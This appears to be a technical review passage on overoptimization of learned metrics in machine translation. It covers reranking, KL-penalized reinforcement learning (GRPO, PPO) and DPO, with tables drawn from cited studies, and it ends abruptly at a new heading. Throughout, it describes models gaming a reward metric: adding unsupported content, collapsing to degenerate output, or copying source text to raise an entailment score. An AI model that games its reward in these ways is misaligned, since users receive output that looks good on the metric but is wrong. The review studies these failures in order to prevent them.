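### Quality estimates alone and in combination

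In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) tested learned metrics on larger pools and had people judge the results. Their main experiments used strong English-to-German and English-to-Russian models from WMT19. Each model generated up to 200 candidates per sentence by nucleus sampling. One reranker chose the candidate with the highest COMET-QE score. Another, the tuned reranker, combined COMET-QE with log-probability and three other QE models, with weights fitted to COMET by MERT. They also tried MBR decoding with COMET, alone and after the tuned reranker had narrowed the pool.

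Professional translators rated 300 sentences per language pair from 1 to 5, and other translators marked errors under an MQM scheme. Higher MQM scores are better here, and a text without errors scores 100.

| Direction | Method | BLEU | COMET | Rating | MQM | Major and critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | Beam search | 23.86 | 0.536 | 3.62 | 79.78 | 288 |
| | COMET-QE alone | 20.32 | 0.621 | 3.25 | 76.25 | 334 |
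| | Tuned reranker | 22.42 | 0.644 | 3.65 | 85.97 | 186 |
| | MBR | 23.67 | 0.624 | 3.66 | 83.65 | 222 |
| | Tuned reranker, then MBR | 23.21 | 0.674 | 3.72 | 86.78 | 179 |
| English to German | Beam search | 36.01 | 0.580 | 4.28 | 95.66 | 139 |
| | COMET-QE alone | 29.83 | 0.601 | 4.19 | 93.47 | 204 |
| | Tuned reranker | 34.26 | 0.628 | 4.33 | 96.20 | 109 |
| | MBR | 33.04 | 0.636 | 4.27 | 94.38 | 161 |
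| | Tuned reranker, then MBR | 34.20 | 0.642 | 4.30 | 95.44 | 138 |

Choosing translations by COMET-QE alone is a clear case of overoptimization. A developer who tracked only COMET would have adopted a worse system for both Russian and German. For Russian, COMET rose by 0.085 while the human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25 and critical errors increased from 49 to 80. For German, COMET rose slightly while major errors increased by almost half.

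The tuned reranker did better than beam search on every human measure, but its ratings improved by only 0.03 for Russian and 0.05 for German, and neither difference is statistically significant. The Russian MQM gain is significant and came largely from word choice, where errors fell by about half. In two further experiments with much smaller models, the tuned reranker raised ratings from 3.68 to 3.90 for English to German and from 3.92 to 4.05 for English to French, and both gains are statistically significant. Reranking with COMET-QE alone gave ratings of 3.67 and 3.63 in these two experiments.

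The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between the two rerankers comes from log-probability, because the tuned reranker also had three additional QE models and weights fitted to COMET. Different QE models make somewhat different mistakes, so a combination can be more reliable than any one of them, even without log-probability. For English to Russian, the four QE models scored between 0.548 and 0.621 on COMET when used separately, and the tuned reranker reached 0.644.

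The BLEU scores don't show whether log-probability helped the tuned reranker either. For German, the tuned reranker's BLEU was 4.4 points higher than that of COMET-QE alone. Log-probability could have contributed to this gain by favoring common wording, but so could MBART-QE, one of the added QE models, which by itself scored 3.1 points higher than COMET-QE. Fernandes and colleagues publish neither the fitted weights nor results for a tuned reranker without log-probability. Isolating its effect would require fitting the weights twice on the same candidates, once with log-probability and once without. Deleting the term from a finished reranker could understate how well the other features work without it, because MERT set their weights with log-probability present.

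### Why probability is a poor guide to quality

A German news sentence reports that an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning that people could have seen it coming. Beam search translated this as "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", with a log-probability of −2.82. A human translator wrote "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'", which had a log-probability of −18.1 under the same model. The literal, wrong translation was therefore about 4 million times as probable as the correct one. At a beta of 0.05, the correct translation would have to score about 0.76 higher on the metric to outrank it.

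Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) argue in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* that probability and quality are only vaguely related. They drew 1,000 samples for each sentence, selected one by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with various metrics, and had professional translators mark the errors. In English-to-German translation, beam search outputs had an average log-probability of −11.5 and an error score of 2.03, where lower is better. Translations selected by MBR with BLEURT were much less probable, at −24.4, but had a better error score of 1.66. The human translations were the least probable, at −38.0, and had by far the best error score, at 0.39.

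Similarly probable translations could also differ in quality. MBR with BLEU and MBR with YiSi, an older metric based on word similarity, produced translations with average log-probabilities of −11.2 and −11.4, but their error scores were 1.86 and 2.45. The pattern was weaker from German to English. MBR with BLEURT again selected less probable translations with slightly fewer errors, though the difference was not significant. The human translation was the worst because it contained critical mistakes.

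Freitag and colleagues then tested using log-probability to shrink the candidate pool. Keeping the most probable candidates gave lower BLEURT scores than keeping the same number at random. They also used BLEURT to guide the selection, so this result is less convincing than the human evaluation.

*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect a trade-off between probability and reward in a model that has already had metric training. It starts from the earlier formula, in which log π*(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β minus a constant for each source sentence. In a large set of samples from π*, the average of log π*(y) is close to a fixed number, so the averages of log π₀(y) and r(y)/β add up to nearly a constant. A set with a higher average reward therefore has a lower average log probability under the starting model. For transformers,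 the chance that a set of samples departs from this pattern shrinks exponentially with the size of the set. The paper suggests that developers could use the sampling temperature to choose a point along the trade-off.

The theorem concerns averages over samples from π*, so it doesn't imply that making a translation less probable makes it better. "Quality" in the theorem means the reward, so an error that the metric overrates also counts as quality. If a developer reranks translations by adding λ r(y) for the same metric to the trained model's log-probabilities, the total is log π₀(y) + (1/β + λ) r(y), apart from a constant. The metric then counts twice, and the starting model provides less protection than λ alone would suggest.

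### Using log-probability as a veto

Log-probability might still help rule out bad candidates, even if it can't rank the good ones. Part of the study by Freitag and colleagues supports this. They selected the sample with the highest score from the 1,000 for each English sentence, using the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET-QE. Translators then rated the German outputs from 0 to 6.

| Output | Log-probability | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | Human rating |
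|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −11.5 | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT | −24.4 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Highest COMET-QE 2020 | −31.7 | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| Highest COMET-QE 2021 | −32.8 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |
| Human translation | −38.0 | 39.7 | 11.4 | not rated |

Both QE models selected some translations with crucial errors and some unrelated to the source sentence. These selections were on average 7 to 8 nats less probable than the good MBR translations, so a penalty on improbable text would have lowered their scores.

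The human translations average −38.0, lower than either set of bad selections, so a fixed threshold strict enough to exclude most of the bad text would also exclude much of the best text. This is less of a problem in practice because the pool contains only the model's own outputs, but the threshold could still exclude a good translation with unusual wording.

A weighted sum has a different weakness: on these averages, it never ranks the MBR translations first, even though people rated them highest. They score lower than beam search on both log-probability and COMET-QE 2021, so no positive combination of the two would put them first. With COMET-QE 2020, beam search has the highest total until the QE weight reaches about 0.82 nats per point, and above that the QE model's own selections do. Reranking works on individual sentences, not averages, so this calculation is only a rough guide. But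 a log-probability weight large enough to keep out the bad selections could easily make the reranker choose translations similar to those from beam search.

Developers can also use probability earlier, to rule out unlikely text while generating the candidates. Fernandes and colleagues found that reranking plain samples usually gave much worse results than beam search on automatic metrics, but the same rerankers did well with candidates from nucleus sampling or beam search. Part of the cause was label smoothing, a common training technique that moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others, making nonsense tokens slightly more likely at every step. Training without it helped plain sampling but did not close the gap.

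Such a filter removes many bad candidates, but it did not make COMET-QE safe for reranking. The reranker that lowered Russian ratings from 3.62 to 3.25 was already choosing from nucleus samples. Its bad selections contained no extremely improbable tokens, so rejecting translations with low log-probability might have missed many of them too.

The pool of candidate translations matters more when the translation model is weak. Freitag and colleagues found that with a model a quarter of the size, even MBR with BLEURT lowered the human rating from 4.31 to 3.55, although the BLEURT score rose slightly.

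Better QE models reduce the need for a veto based on model probability. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis (2024) note in *Don't Rank, Combine!* that early QE-only reranking did worse than beam search, but newer QE models do better. In their tests, using COMETKiwi to choose among five English-to-German candidates raised BLEURT from 69.8 to 71.0 for Llama-2-7B and from 74.8 to 75.2 for TowerBase-7B, a model specialized for translation. Their evaluation relied on automatic metrics, and with five candidates, a flawed metric has few chances to select a bad one.

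### Probability without a separate term

Log-probability is no longer a standard feature in reranking. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the top systems in the WMT general translation tasks of 2024 and 2025 used reranking, either to produce final translations or to create training data. The most common methods were MBR decoding and QE reranking, neither of which includes a log-probability term in its standard form.

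In MBR decoding, probability still affects the result through sampling. A probable translation appears more often among the samples, so candidates similar to it get higher scores. Freitag and colleagues point out that this makes a separate probability term unnecessary. An output unrelated to the source usually loses because few samples resemble it. QE-only reranking lacks this protection. MBR also handles multiple wordings of the same meaning better, because good paraphrases raise one another's average similarity.

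Jinnai and colleagues applied the same idea to best-of-N selection. One version of regularized best-of-N uses log-probability and gave a marginal gain. They also proposed a version that adds a term for the candidate's average similarity to the other samples, so the reranker favors high-scoring outputs that are also typical of the model.

Neither QUEST nor its successor, *Sample, Don't Search*, shows how much a separate probability term helps in translation. QUEST's main experiments left the term out, and those in *Sample, Don't Search* covered other tasks.

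Without a log-probability term, pool size is the main limit on how far QE reranking can move from the translation model. Chen and colleagues tested this indirectly while trying to make reranking faster. Their method generates eight candidates at a time and stops when the best score barely improves. They compared it with reranking a full pool of 512 samples on the WMT24 test sets, using COMETKiwi to choose the translation.

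With Hy-MT2, the strongest of the three translation models, the quickest setting lowered the COMETKiwi score from 0.837 to 0.829. However, chrF++, a variant of chrF, rose from 47.7 to 48.8, and the error score from GEMBA, a language model prompted to mark translation errors, improved from −2.37 to −2.03. MBR decoding with the full pool did better on both, scoring 49.9 on chrF++ and −1.79 on GEMBA. TranslateGemma also improved on chrF++ and GEMBA when the search stopped early, though two other learned metrics fell slightly. For Qwen3, a general-purpose model with weaker translations, stopping early improved only chrF++ and worsened the other three scores. A smaller pool can therefore limit overoptimization, but it also gives a weak model fewer chances to produce a good translation.

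## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

A reranker generates and scores many candidates for every new sentence. Reinforcement learning moves that work into training, so the trained model needs to generate only one translation per sentence. The strength of the KL penalty depends partly on beta and partly on easily overlooked details of the algorithm. Several recent translation systems omit the penalty.

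### One training step

Most recent work on translation uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Suppose the model samples four translations of a sentence, and COMET scores them 0.80, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.90. GRPO turns each score into an advantage, which measures how the translation compares with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − m) / s

Here m is the group's mean score and s is its standard deviation. With m = 0.85 and s = 0.036, the advantages are −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. Training lowers the probability of the first two translations and raises that of the last two, in proportion to their advantages.

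Clipping limits the size of the change. For each translation, the algorithm computes ρ, the translation's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The translation contributes to the objective the smaller of ρA, where A is its advantage, and ρA computed with ρ clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. A translation with a positive advantage stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Since ρ starts at 1, clipping matters only when the algorithm makes several updates from the same samples.

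The updated model then generates new samples, and ρ starts again from 1. Clipping limits each round but not the total, and twenty rounds of 20% growth would multiply a probability by 38. Only the KL term compares the model with its starting point. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, print the usual objective, which averages the following over the group:

min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 0.8, 1.2) A_i ) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

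PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm, clips in the same way but computes the advantage differently. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the score a partial translation will eventually receive. The advantage is the actual score minus this prediction. PPO can therefore learn from a single translation per sentence, but it needs memory for the extra network.

### Inside the reward or added to the loss

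A developer can subtract the penalty from each translation's score before computing the advantages:

r′(y) = r(y) − β log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

Suppose earlier training has made the 0.90 translation 7.4 times as probable as it was under the starting model, a log-ratio of 2 nats, and has left the probabilities of the other three unchanged. At a beta of 0.05, the penalty is 0.10, which lowers the translation's score to 0.80. That equals the worst candidate's score, so the algorithm now makes this translation less likely. The average log-ratio over the model's own outputs is the KL divergence, so this version has the shared formula as its optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also derives this result.

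GRPO usually adds beta times an estimate of the divergence to the training loss instead of changing the score. The two versions can push the model toward different results.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact KL divergence is infeasible to compute because it requires a sum over every possible translation. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the divergence between whole outputs equals the sum of the expected divergences at each position, but training software normally estimates it from the probabilities of the tokens the model sampled. An implementation that averages over tokens instead of summing them divides the penalty by the output's length relative to the reward, unless it averages the reward term in the same way.

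Three common estimates of the KL divergence are k1, k2 and k3. For a sampled output y, let d be the log-ratio, log π(y) − log π₀(y). The table applies the estimates to the example in which the starting model gave a correct translation a probability of 0.9 and a padded one 0.1, and training moved both to 0.5. The true divergence is 0.51 nats. The last column gives the downward push on a sampled output's log-probability when the estimate is part of the loss.

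| Estimate | Formula | Correct output | Padded output | Average | Standard deviation | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | d | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 1 |
| k2 | d²/2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.56 | d |
| k3 | e^(−d) − 1 + d | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1 − e^(−d) |

The k1 estimate is unbiased, or right on average, but it varies a lot and can even be negative. The k2 estimate varies less but is biased, here by 0.22 nats. The k3 estimate is unbiased, is never negative and varies the least of the three, which explains its popularity.

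The k3 estimate is this steady only while the two models are similar. If training continues until the padded translation has a probability of 0.99, the true divergence is 2.22 nats, but k3 is 1.39 for the padded output and 84.5 for the correct one, which the model writes 1% of the time. The standard deviation of k3 is then 8.3, compared with 0.68 for k1. A group of eight samples would usually contain only padded outputs and give an estimate that is too low.

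An accurate estimate can also have the wrong gradient. Adding k1 to the loss pushes every output down equally, and because probabilities must add up to 1, these pushes cancel out on average and the penalty does nothing. Adding k1 to the reward works correctly and pushes each output down by d. Adding k2 to the loss gives the same push, so its average gradient is correct even though its value is biased.

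With k3 in the loss, the downward push never exceeds 1. If an output has become 500 times as probable as it was under the starting model, the penalty inside the reward pushes it down by 6.2, and k3 pushes it down by slightly less than 1. On average, k3 follows the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. That divergence mainly penalizes the model for producing less of the text the starting model favored. It gives a weaker penalty for producing text the starting model hardly ever produced, which is the greater worry when a metric has flaws.

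This changes the ideal trained model. Setting the gradient to zero gives

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with three candidates, the shared formula gives the bad translation, C, a probability of 0.12 at a beta of 0.05. With k3 in the loss, C gets about 0.625. Bringing it back down to 0.12 would take a beta of about 0.126. GRPO software generally applies k3 to each token separately, so the limit of 1 applies per token, but a beta tuned for one version of the penalty still does not carry over to the other.

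### How GRPO's normalization weakens the penalty

The three-candidate calculation used raw metric scores, whereas GRPO divides them by s. With the KL term in the loss, and s treated as fixed during a step, the objective for one source sentence is

Σ π(y) (r(y) − m)/s − β KL

Multiplying everything by s doesn't change which model is best, and m is a constant that can be dropped. That leaves

Σ π(y) r(y) − β s KL

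The effective penalty weight on the metric's own scale is therefore beta times s. For the four translations above, a beta of 0.05 gives an effective weight of 0.05 × 0.036 = 0.0018. In the three-candidate example, the bad translation overtook the best one at a beta of 0.030, so a beta of 0.05 can look safe but be far too weak.

The penalty also weakens as training makes the candidates more alike. Suppose the four scores are later 0.850, 0.854, 0.856 and 0.860. The advantages are the same as before, but s has fallen to 0.0036 and the effective beta to 0.00018. Differences of a few thousandths may be only noise in the metric, but they now push the model as hard as the original differences did. A lead of one standard deviation always offsets the penalty on 1/β nats of divergence, which is 20 nats at a beta of 0.05 and 1,000 nats at 0.001.

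One disastrous candidate in a group raises s and strengthens the penalty for that sentence, while a group of near-duplicates gets almost none.

Subtracting the penalty from the scores before normalizing them avoids the problem, because GRPO then divides the score and the penalty by the same number. Leaving out the division by s also works. With either change, beta sets the same trade-off between score and penalty for every sentence, although the developer then has to choose beta to suit the metric's scale.

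### Varying beta for NLLB-200

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, varied beta in a real translation experiment. They trained two sizes of NLLB-200, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, to translate from English into 13 languages. The reward was the average of COMETKiwi and LaBSE, which measures how close in meaning two sentences in different languages are. Training needed only English source text, and the model sampled 12 translations of each sentence.

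In the main experiment, the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) beat the starting model on chrF++ in all 13 languages. The largest gain was 5.03 points, for Traditional Chinese. A bilingual annotator compared 50 pairs of Traditional Chinese translations produced by the smaller model before and after training, and preferred the trained model's version in 68% of cases and the original in 8%. Similar tests in Bengali, Turkish and Polish, where the chrF++ gains were smaller, found no significant preference.

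To test the penalty, they trained the smaller model on two languages with four values of beta. These are the best chrF++ scores:

| Language | Beta 0 | Beta 0.001 | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 51.14 | 51.03 | 51.23 | 51.14 |
| Traditional Chinese | 19.20 | 18.59 | 18.97 | 18.77 |

The scores differ by at most 0.20 points in Basque and 0.61 in Traditional Chinese, and they show no trend. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that the choice of beta hardly matters and that their training method limits drift without a KL term. The result shows that a developer who saves checkpoints regularly and keeps the best one can do without the penalty in these two languages. The penalty may still be useful, because the best checkpoint comes from before any collapse, and two runs that reach the same peak could end very differently.

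The tested penalties were also weak. GRPO normalizes the scores, so even with the largest beta, a score lead of one standard deviation would offset the standard KL penalty on 20 nats, an almost 500-million-fold increase in an output's probability. A test of strong penalties would need much larger beta values.

Other parts of the setup also limited drift. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues froze NLLB's original weights and trained low-rank adapters, small sets of additional weights that can change the model only in restricted ways. They say the adapters made the KL term unnecessary, but they did not repeat the sweep while training all the weights.

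The clipping formula may also have limited drift. As printed, it compares the current model with the starting model, not with the model that generated the samples. If the code does the same, a good translation stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20% more probable than it was at the start of training, so even the run with a beta of 0 would have had a safeguard against drift.

This version of clipping could also make training unstable. Clipping never limits the update for a translation that has a negative advantage and has already become more probable, and the size of that update is proportional to ρ. In ordinary GRPO, ρ stays close to 1. If ρ is measured against a frozen model, it could reach several hundred late in training, making some updates hundreds of times larger than normal.

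The printed KL formula is unusual too. Feng and colleagues print the standard k3 estimate, which uses the ratio π₀/π. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues print the same expression with the ratio inverted:

π/π₀ − log(π/π₀) − 1

For small changes, the two formulas give nearly the same value. But in the example with the padded translation, the inverted formula averages 1.27 instead of the true 0.51. For an output that has become 500 times as probable, it gives 493, while the standard formula gives 5.2. The inverted formula would be an unbiased estimate of KL(π₀ ‖ π) if the samples came from the starting model, but they come from the model in training.

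The inversion may just be a misprint. If the code contains it, the penalty is much harsher on strange text than the usual one. At a beta of 0.001, though, its push would reach 1 only for outputs that had become about 1,000 times as probable. Either way, the betas in this sweep may not be comparable with those in other papers.

### The collapse in Tibetan

Best-checkpoint scores don't show whether a model gets worse with further training. In a longer run, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained models for 10,000 steps on English news sentences. In Tibetan, the best checkpoints gained 2.47 points of chrF++ for the smaller model and 0.68 for the larger one. With further training, both models fell from starting scores of 23 and 26 to below 2.0.

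The KL penalty was on during this collapse, since the paper lists a beta of 0.001 for every run outside the sweep. Training on Spanish source sentences with a shorter schedule caused a milder failure in Yoruba. The final checkpoint scored 3.43 points below the starting model, although the best checkpoint scored 0.11 above it. Neither language was in the beta sweep, so it is unknown whether a larger beta would have prevented the damage.

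Garcia-Estrada and colleagues blame the normalization. As the 12 translations' scores became almost identical, s shrank toward zero, and GRPO amplified tiny differences into large updates. They had added 0.0001 to s to prevent this, which was enough for 3,000 steps but not for 10,000. Their account fits the result that the effective penalty is beta times s, since this penalty, measured on the metric's own scale, almost disappears as s shrinks. However, no normalized advantage in a group of 12 can be larger than about 3.3, so the advantages don't grow without limit. Instead, they stay at full size even when the remaining differences are mostly noise.

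The reward was also unusually poor for Tibetan. Before training, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues scored six versions of each of 50 sentences, ranging from a human translation to nonsense. COMETKiwi's scores correlated with quality at only 0.12 in Tibetan, compared with at least 0.81 in every other language. Half of the reward was therefore close to noise, and a KL penalty can only slow a model as it moves toward a bad target. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues recommend using separate development data to decide when to stop early, and for this setup the evidence for early stopping is stronger than for any value of beta.

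### PPO compared with REINFORCE

Another way to look for the penalty's effect is to compare PPO with an algorithm that lacks its safeguards, such as REINFORCE, which multiplies each output's reward by the gradient of its log-probability. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) trained NLLB with both algorithms on English-to-French translation. The reward came from xCOMET, a learned metric that also marks the errors in a translation. In some runs it scored the whole sentence, and in others it scored each token by the severity of the error there.

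| Reward | Algorithm | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 | xCOMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Supervised training | 45.63 | 67.59 | 86.01 | 91.07 | 74.41 | 71.78 |
| Sentence | REINFORCE | 45.70 | 67.58 | 86.11 | 91.29 | 74.43 | 71.75 |
| Sentence | PPO | 45.68 | 67.61 | 86.03 | 91.67 | 74.45 | 71.77 |
| Token | REINFORCE | 46.07 | 60.60 | 86.24 | 91.77 | 74.98 | 71.87 |
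| Token | PPO | 46.58 | 60.07 | 87.17 | 92.17 | 75.58 | 72.80 |

With sentence scores, PPO led by 0.38 points on xCOMET, the metric it was optimizing, and the two algorithms were within 0.08 points of each other on every other metric. PPO raised the reward more, but there is no sign that its translations were better. With token scores, PPO led on every metric except chrF. Both algorithms lost about 7 points of chrF compared with supervised training, which is odd because BLEU, which also measures overlap with human translations, rose.

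Ramos and colleagues credit PPO's advantage to clipping and KL control together. They did not test the two separately or report the KL term's weight, so the comparison provides little evidence about the penalty itself. Human ratings do provide some evidence that PPO training can help. Two professional translators scored 200 English-to-German sentences from 0 to 100. The first translator's scores averaged 64.5 for the supervised model and 66.8 for the model trained by PPO on sentence scores. The second translator's averages were 54.2 and 57.6.

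### Which recent systems keep the penalty

Many translation systems from 2025 and 2026 use no KL penalty or don't report one. Among them, *R1-T1* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reason before it translates and rewards it with COMET, and *PEGRL* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the model edit its own drafts and uses the scores of the edited versions to train both drafting and editing.

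| System | Reward | KL term | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-T1 (2025) | COMET | None in the printed update | Not given |
| MT-R1-Zero (2025) | BLEU, COMETKiwi or both | Printed in the objective | 0 |
| RIVAL (2025) | A learned preference score, with or without predicted BLEU | Printed in the objective | 0 |
| PEGRL (2026) | COMETKiwi plus chrF++ or BLEU | None described | Not given |
| NLLB-200 with GRPO (2026) | COMETKiwi plus LaBSE | Added to the loss | 0.001 |

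A paper's objective can include a KL term that was inactive during training. RIVAL, by Li and colleagues, includes one but sets its weight to 0, so the model's invented content is an example of overoptimization without a KL penalty. R1-T1 is less clear. Its printed formula has no KL term, but it uses a modified form of REINFORCE++, whose original version includes a KL penalty, so the code may contain one.

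Feng and colleagues removed the KL penalty from MT-R1-Zero because it tended to stop the model from exploring responses of different lengths. The model writes out its reasoning before the translation, so a KL penalty on the whole output constrains both. The starting model's probabilities may be a sensible guide to what a translation should look like, but they are a poor guide to reasoning, which the model has only begun to learn. Applying the penalty only to the translation would be a natural compromise.

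These systems can also limit the damage from a flawed metric by adding a score for overlap with human translations, such as BLEU, to the reward. Feng and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on English-to-Chinese translation, starting from a COMETKiwi score of 52.05 and a BLEU score of 15.90. Rewarding COMETKiwi alone raised these to 69.75 and 24.32. Rewarding both metrics gave 65.05 and 36.27, a somewhat lower COMETKiwi score but about 12 more points of BLEU.

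When Li and colleagues trained an English-to-Chinese model for three rounds on the preference score alone, COMETKiwi rose from 69.64 to 71.91 while BLEU fell from 33.34 to 30.14. When the reward model also predicted BLEU, COMETKiwi rose to 72.60 and BLEU to 39.39. Including BLEU in the reward keeps the model close to human wording rather than to its own earlier outputs. However, it requires human translations, and neither study had people judge whether the versions with higher BLEU were better.

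Shen and colleagues use BLEU or chrF++ in the same way. They also give repetitive or excessively long outputs a reward of −1, a rule similar to those in the repaired version of RAFT.

R1-T1 shows how hard it can be to tell whether training without a reported KL penalty has gone wrong. Its average COMET score on languages seen in training was 0.626, compared with 0.623 for ordinary supervised training, but COMET was also its reward. The paper presents a change from "the meeting was held" to "the critical meeting was held to address urgent concerns" as an improvement. Unless the source mentions the urgency, the model has added information, an error of a kind that a metric may reward.

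Training without a penalty does not cause immediate collapse, partly because the model learns from its own samples. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that these samples are already reasonably probable under the model, so each update stays near the current model. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that learning from its own samples biases reinforcement learning toward solutions with a low KL divergence from the original model, and that this divergence predicts how much the model forgets of its earlier skills. But this is only a tendency, and an NLLB model trained on its own samples with RAFT still collapsed on low-resource languages.

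### A case from summarization

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, rewarded a summarizer when a separate model judged that the source document supported the summary. They also penalized KL divergence from the supervised model they started from. Human raters found the summaries more faithful to the source, more concise and better at picking out the important points.

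A model can raise its entailment score by copying sentences from the document, which always supports them, or by writing vague summaries, which are less likely to contain mistakes than detailed ones. Roit and colleagues therefore examined whether summaries became less informative or copied more as consistency improved. A KL penalty offers little protection against copying if the starting model already copies often, because copying more often then adds few nats to the KL divergence.

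## Preference training on metric-ranked pairs

Reinforcement learning needs new translations and scores throughout training, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a fixed set of translation pairs that the developer scores once beforehand. The DPO loss includes the starting model's probabilities and the beta from the shared formula, but this beta controls the KL divergence only loosely.

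### Turning scores into winners and losers

The developer samples several translations of each source sentence, usually from the starting model, and scores them with a metric. The developer then pairs a high-scoring translation, as the winner, with a low-scoring one, as the loser. In their paper on ties in DPO, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, scored them with BLEURT against a human translation, and paired the highest-scoring one with the lowest.

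Drawing more samples gives the metric's flaws more influence. A defect that appears in one sample in a hundred and always gets the top score would be in the preferred sample for 28% of these pairs, compared with 8% of RAFT's groups of eight.

The pairs record only which translation scored higher. A BLEURT lead of 0.30 and one of 0.003 count the same in training, so developers often discard pairs with close scores. Choosing one minimum gap for several languages is hard. *CRPO* (2025) reports that, for one method, a threshold of 0.6 kept about three pairs per sentence from English to Chinese, but only 20% of the source sentences from English to German.

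### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the ideal trained model and solve it for the score:

r(y) = β log [ π*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β log Z

They then use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning. With y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser,

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

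Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2.94 gives 95%. Z is the same for both translations, so it cancels out of the difference, which leaves β m, where

m = log [ π(y_w) / π₀(y_w) ] − log [ π(y_l) / π₀(y_l) ]

The margin m shows, in nats, how far training has moved the winner ahead of the loser compared with the starting model. DPO trains the model so that the recorded winners have a high probability of winning, and the loss for one pair is

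−log σ(β m)

Before training, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Each update raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight of β σ(−β m) that shrinks as β m grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

Beta therefore sets how large the margin between the two translations must grow before the gradient fades. A 95% chance of winning requires a margin of 29 nats at a beta of 0.1 but only 2.5 nats at a beta of 1.2. Measurements by Chen and colleagues fit this. On held-out Chinese-English pairs, β m averaged 8.2, 9.5 and 10.0 at betas of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, which corresponds to margins of 82, 19 and 10 nats.

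The scores in this derivation are log-odds of winning rather than BLEURT or COMET points, so a DPO beta of 0.1 is not comparable with a beta of 0.1 in reinforcement learning.

### Why beta is an indirect control

For a pair that people prefer one way with probability γ, ideal DPO training multiplies the starting odds of the winner against the loser by

[ γ / (1 − γ) ]^(1/β)

If 80% of people prefer the winner, the factor is about 3.2 at a beta of 1.2 and about a million at a beta of 0.1. But a metric ranks the same pair the same way every time, so the winner is preferred 100% of the time and the factor is infinite at any beta. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the KL regularization weakens as preferences become more certain, whatever its weight. Reinforcement learning on a metric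 avoids this problem because the difference between two metric scores is finite.

With metric-ranked pairs, m stops growing only because the gradient shrinks and training ends, so the learning rate and the number of updates help control it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as an extra form of regularization. They also propose a different loss, IPO, which in one common form is (β m − 1)². This loss is lowest when m equals 1/β, so the target for m is 10 nats when β is 0.1.

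The margin m does not determine the KL divergence, because m depends only on the two translations in the pair. Suppose the starting model gives the winner a probability of 0.30, the loser 0.10, and a repetitive, useless output 0.000001, with the remaining probability spread over other good translations. The table shows two models that training could produce.

| Model | Winner | Loser | Repetitive output | Other translations | m (nats) | KL (nats) |
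|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.000001 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 0.399 | 0.0013 | 0.000001 | 0.60 | 4.6 | 0.11 |
| Model 2 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.97 | 0 | 4.6 | 13.3 |

Both trained models make the winner 300 times as likely as the loser, so their DPO loss is identical at every beta. A KL penalty in reinforcement learning would distinguish them, because it is computed on samples from the model being trained. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of IPO, which also controls the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities but not either probability itself.

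This can happen in real training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. With the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses, both sequences became less likely, while some sequences absent from the data gained a substantial share of the probability.

They also trained summarizers of three sizes at seven betas and used GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. At the smaller betas, most runs of the largest model peaked within the first quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, reached much higher divergences than the larger ones at the same betas. IPO generally ended with a lower divergence than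 DPO and was less prone to overoptimization.

### A beta sweep in translation

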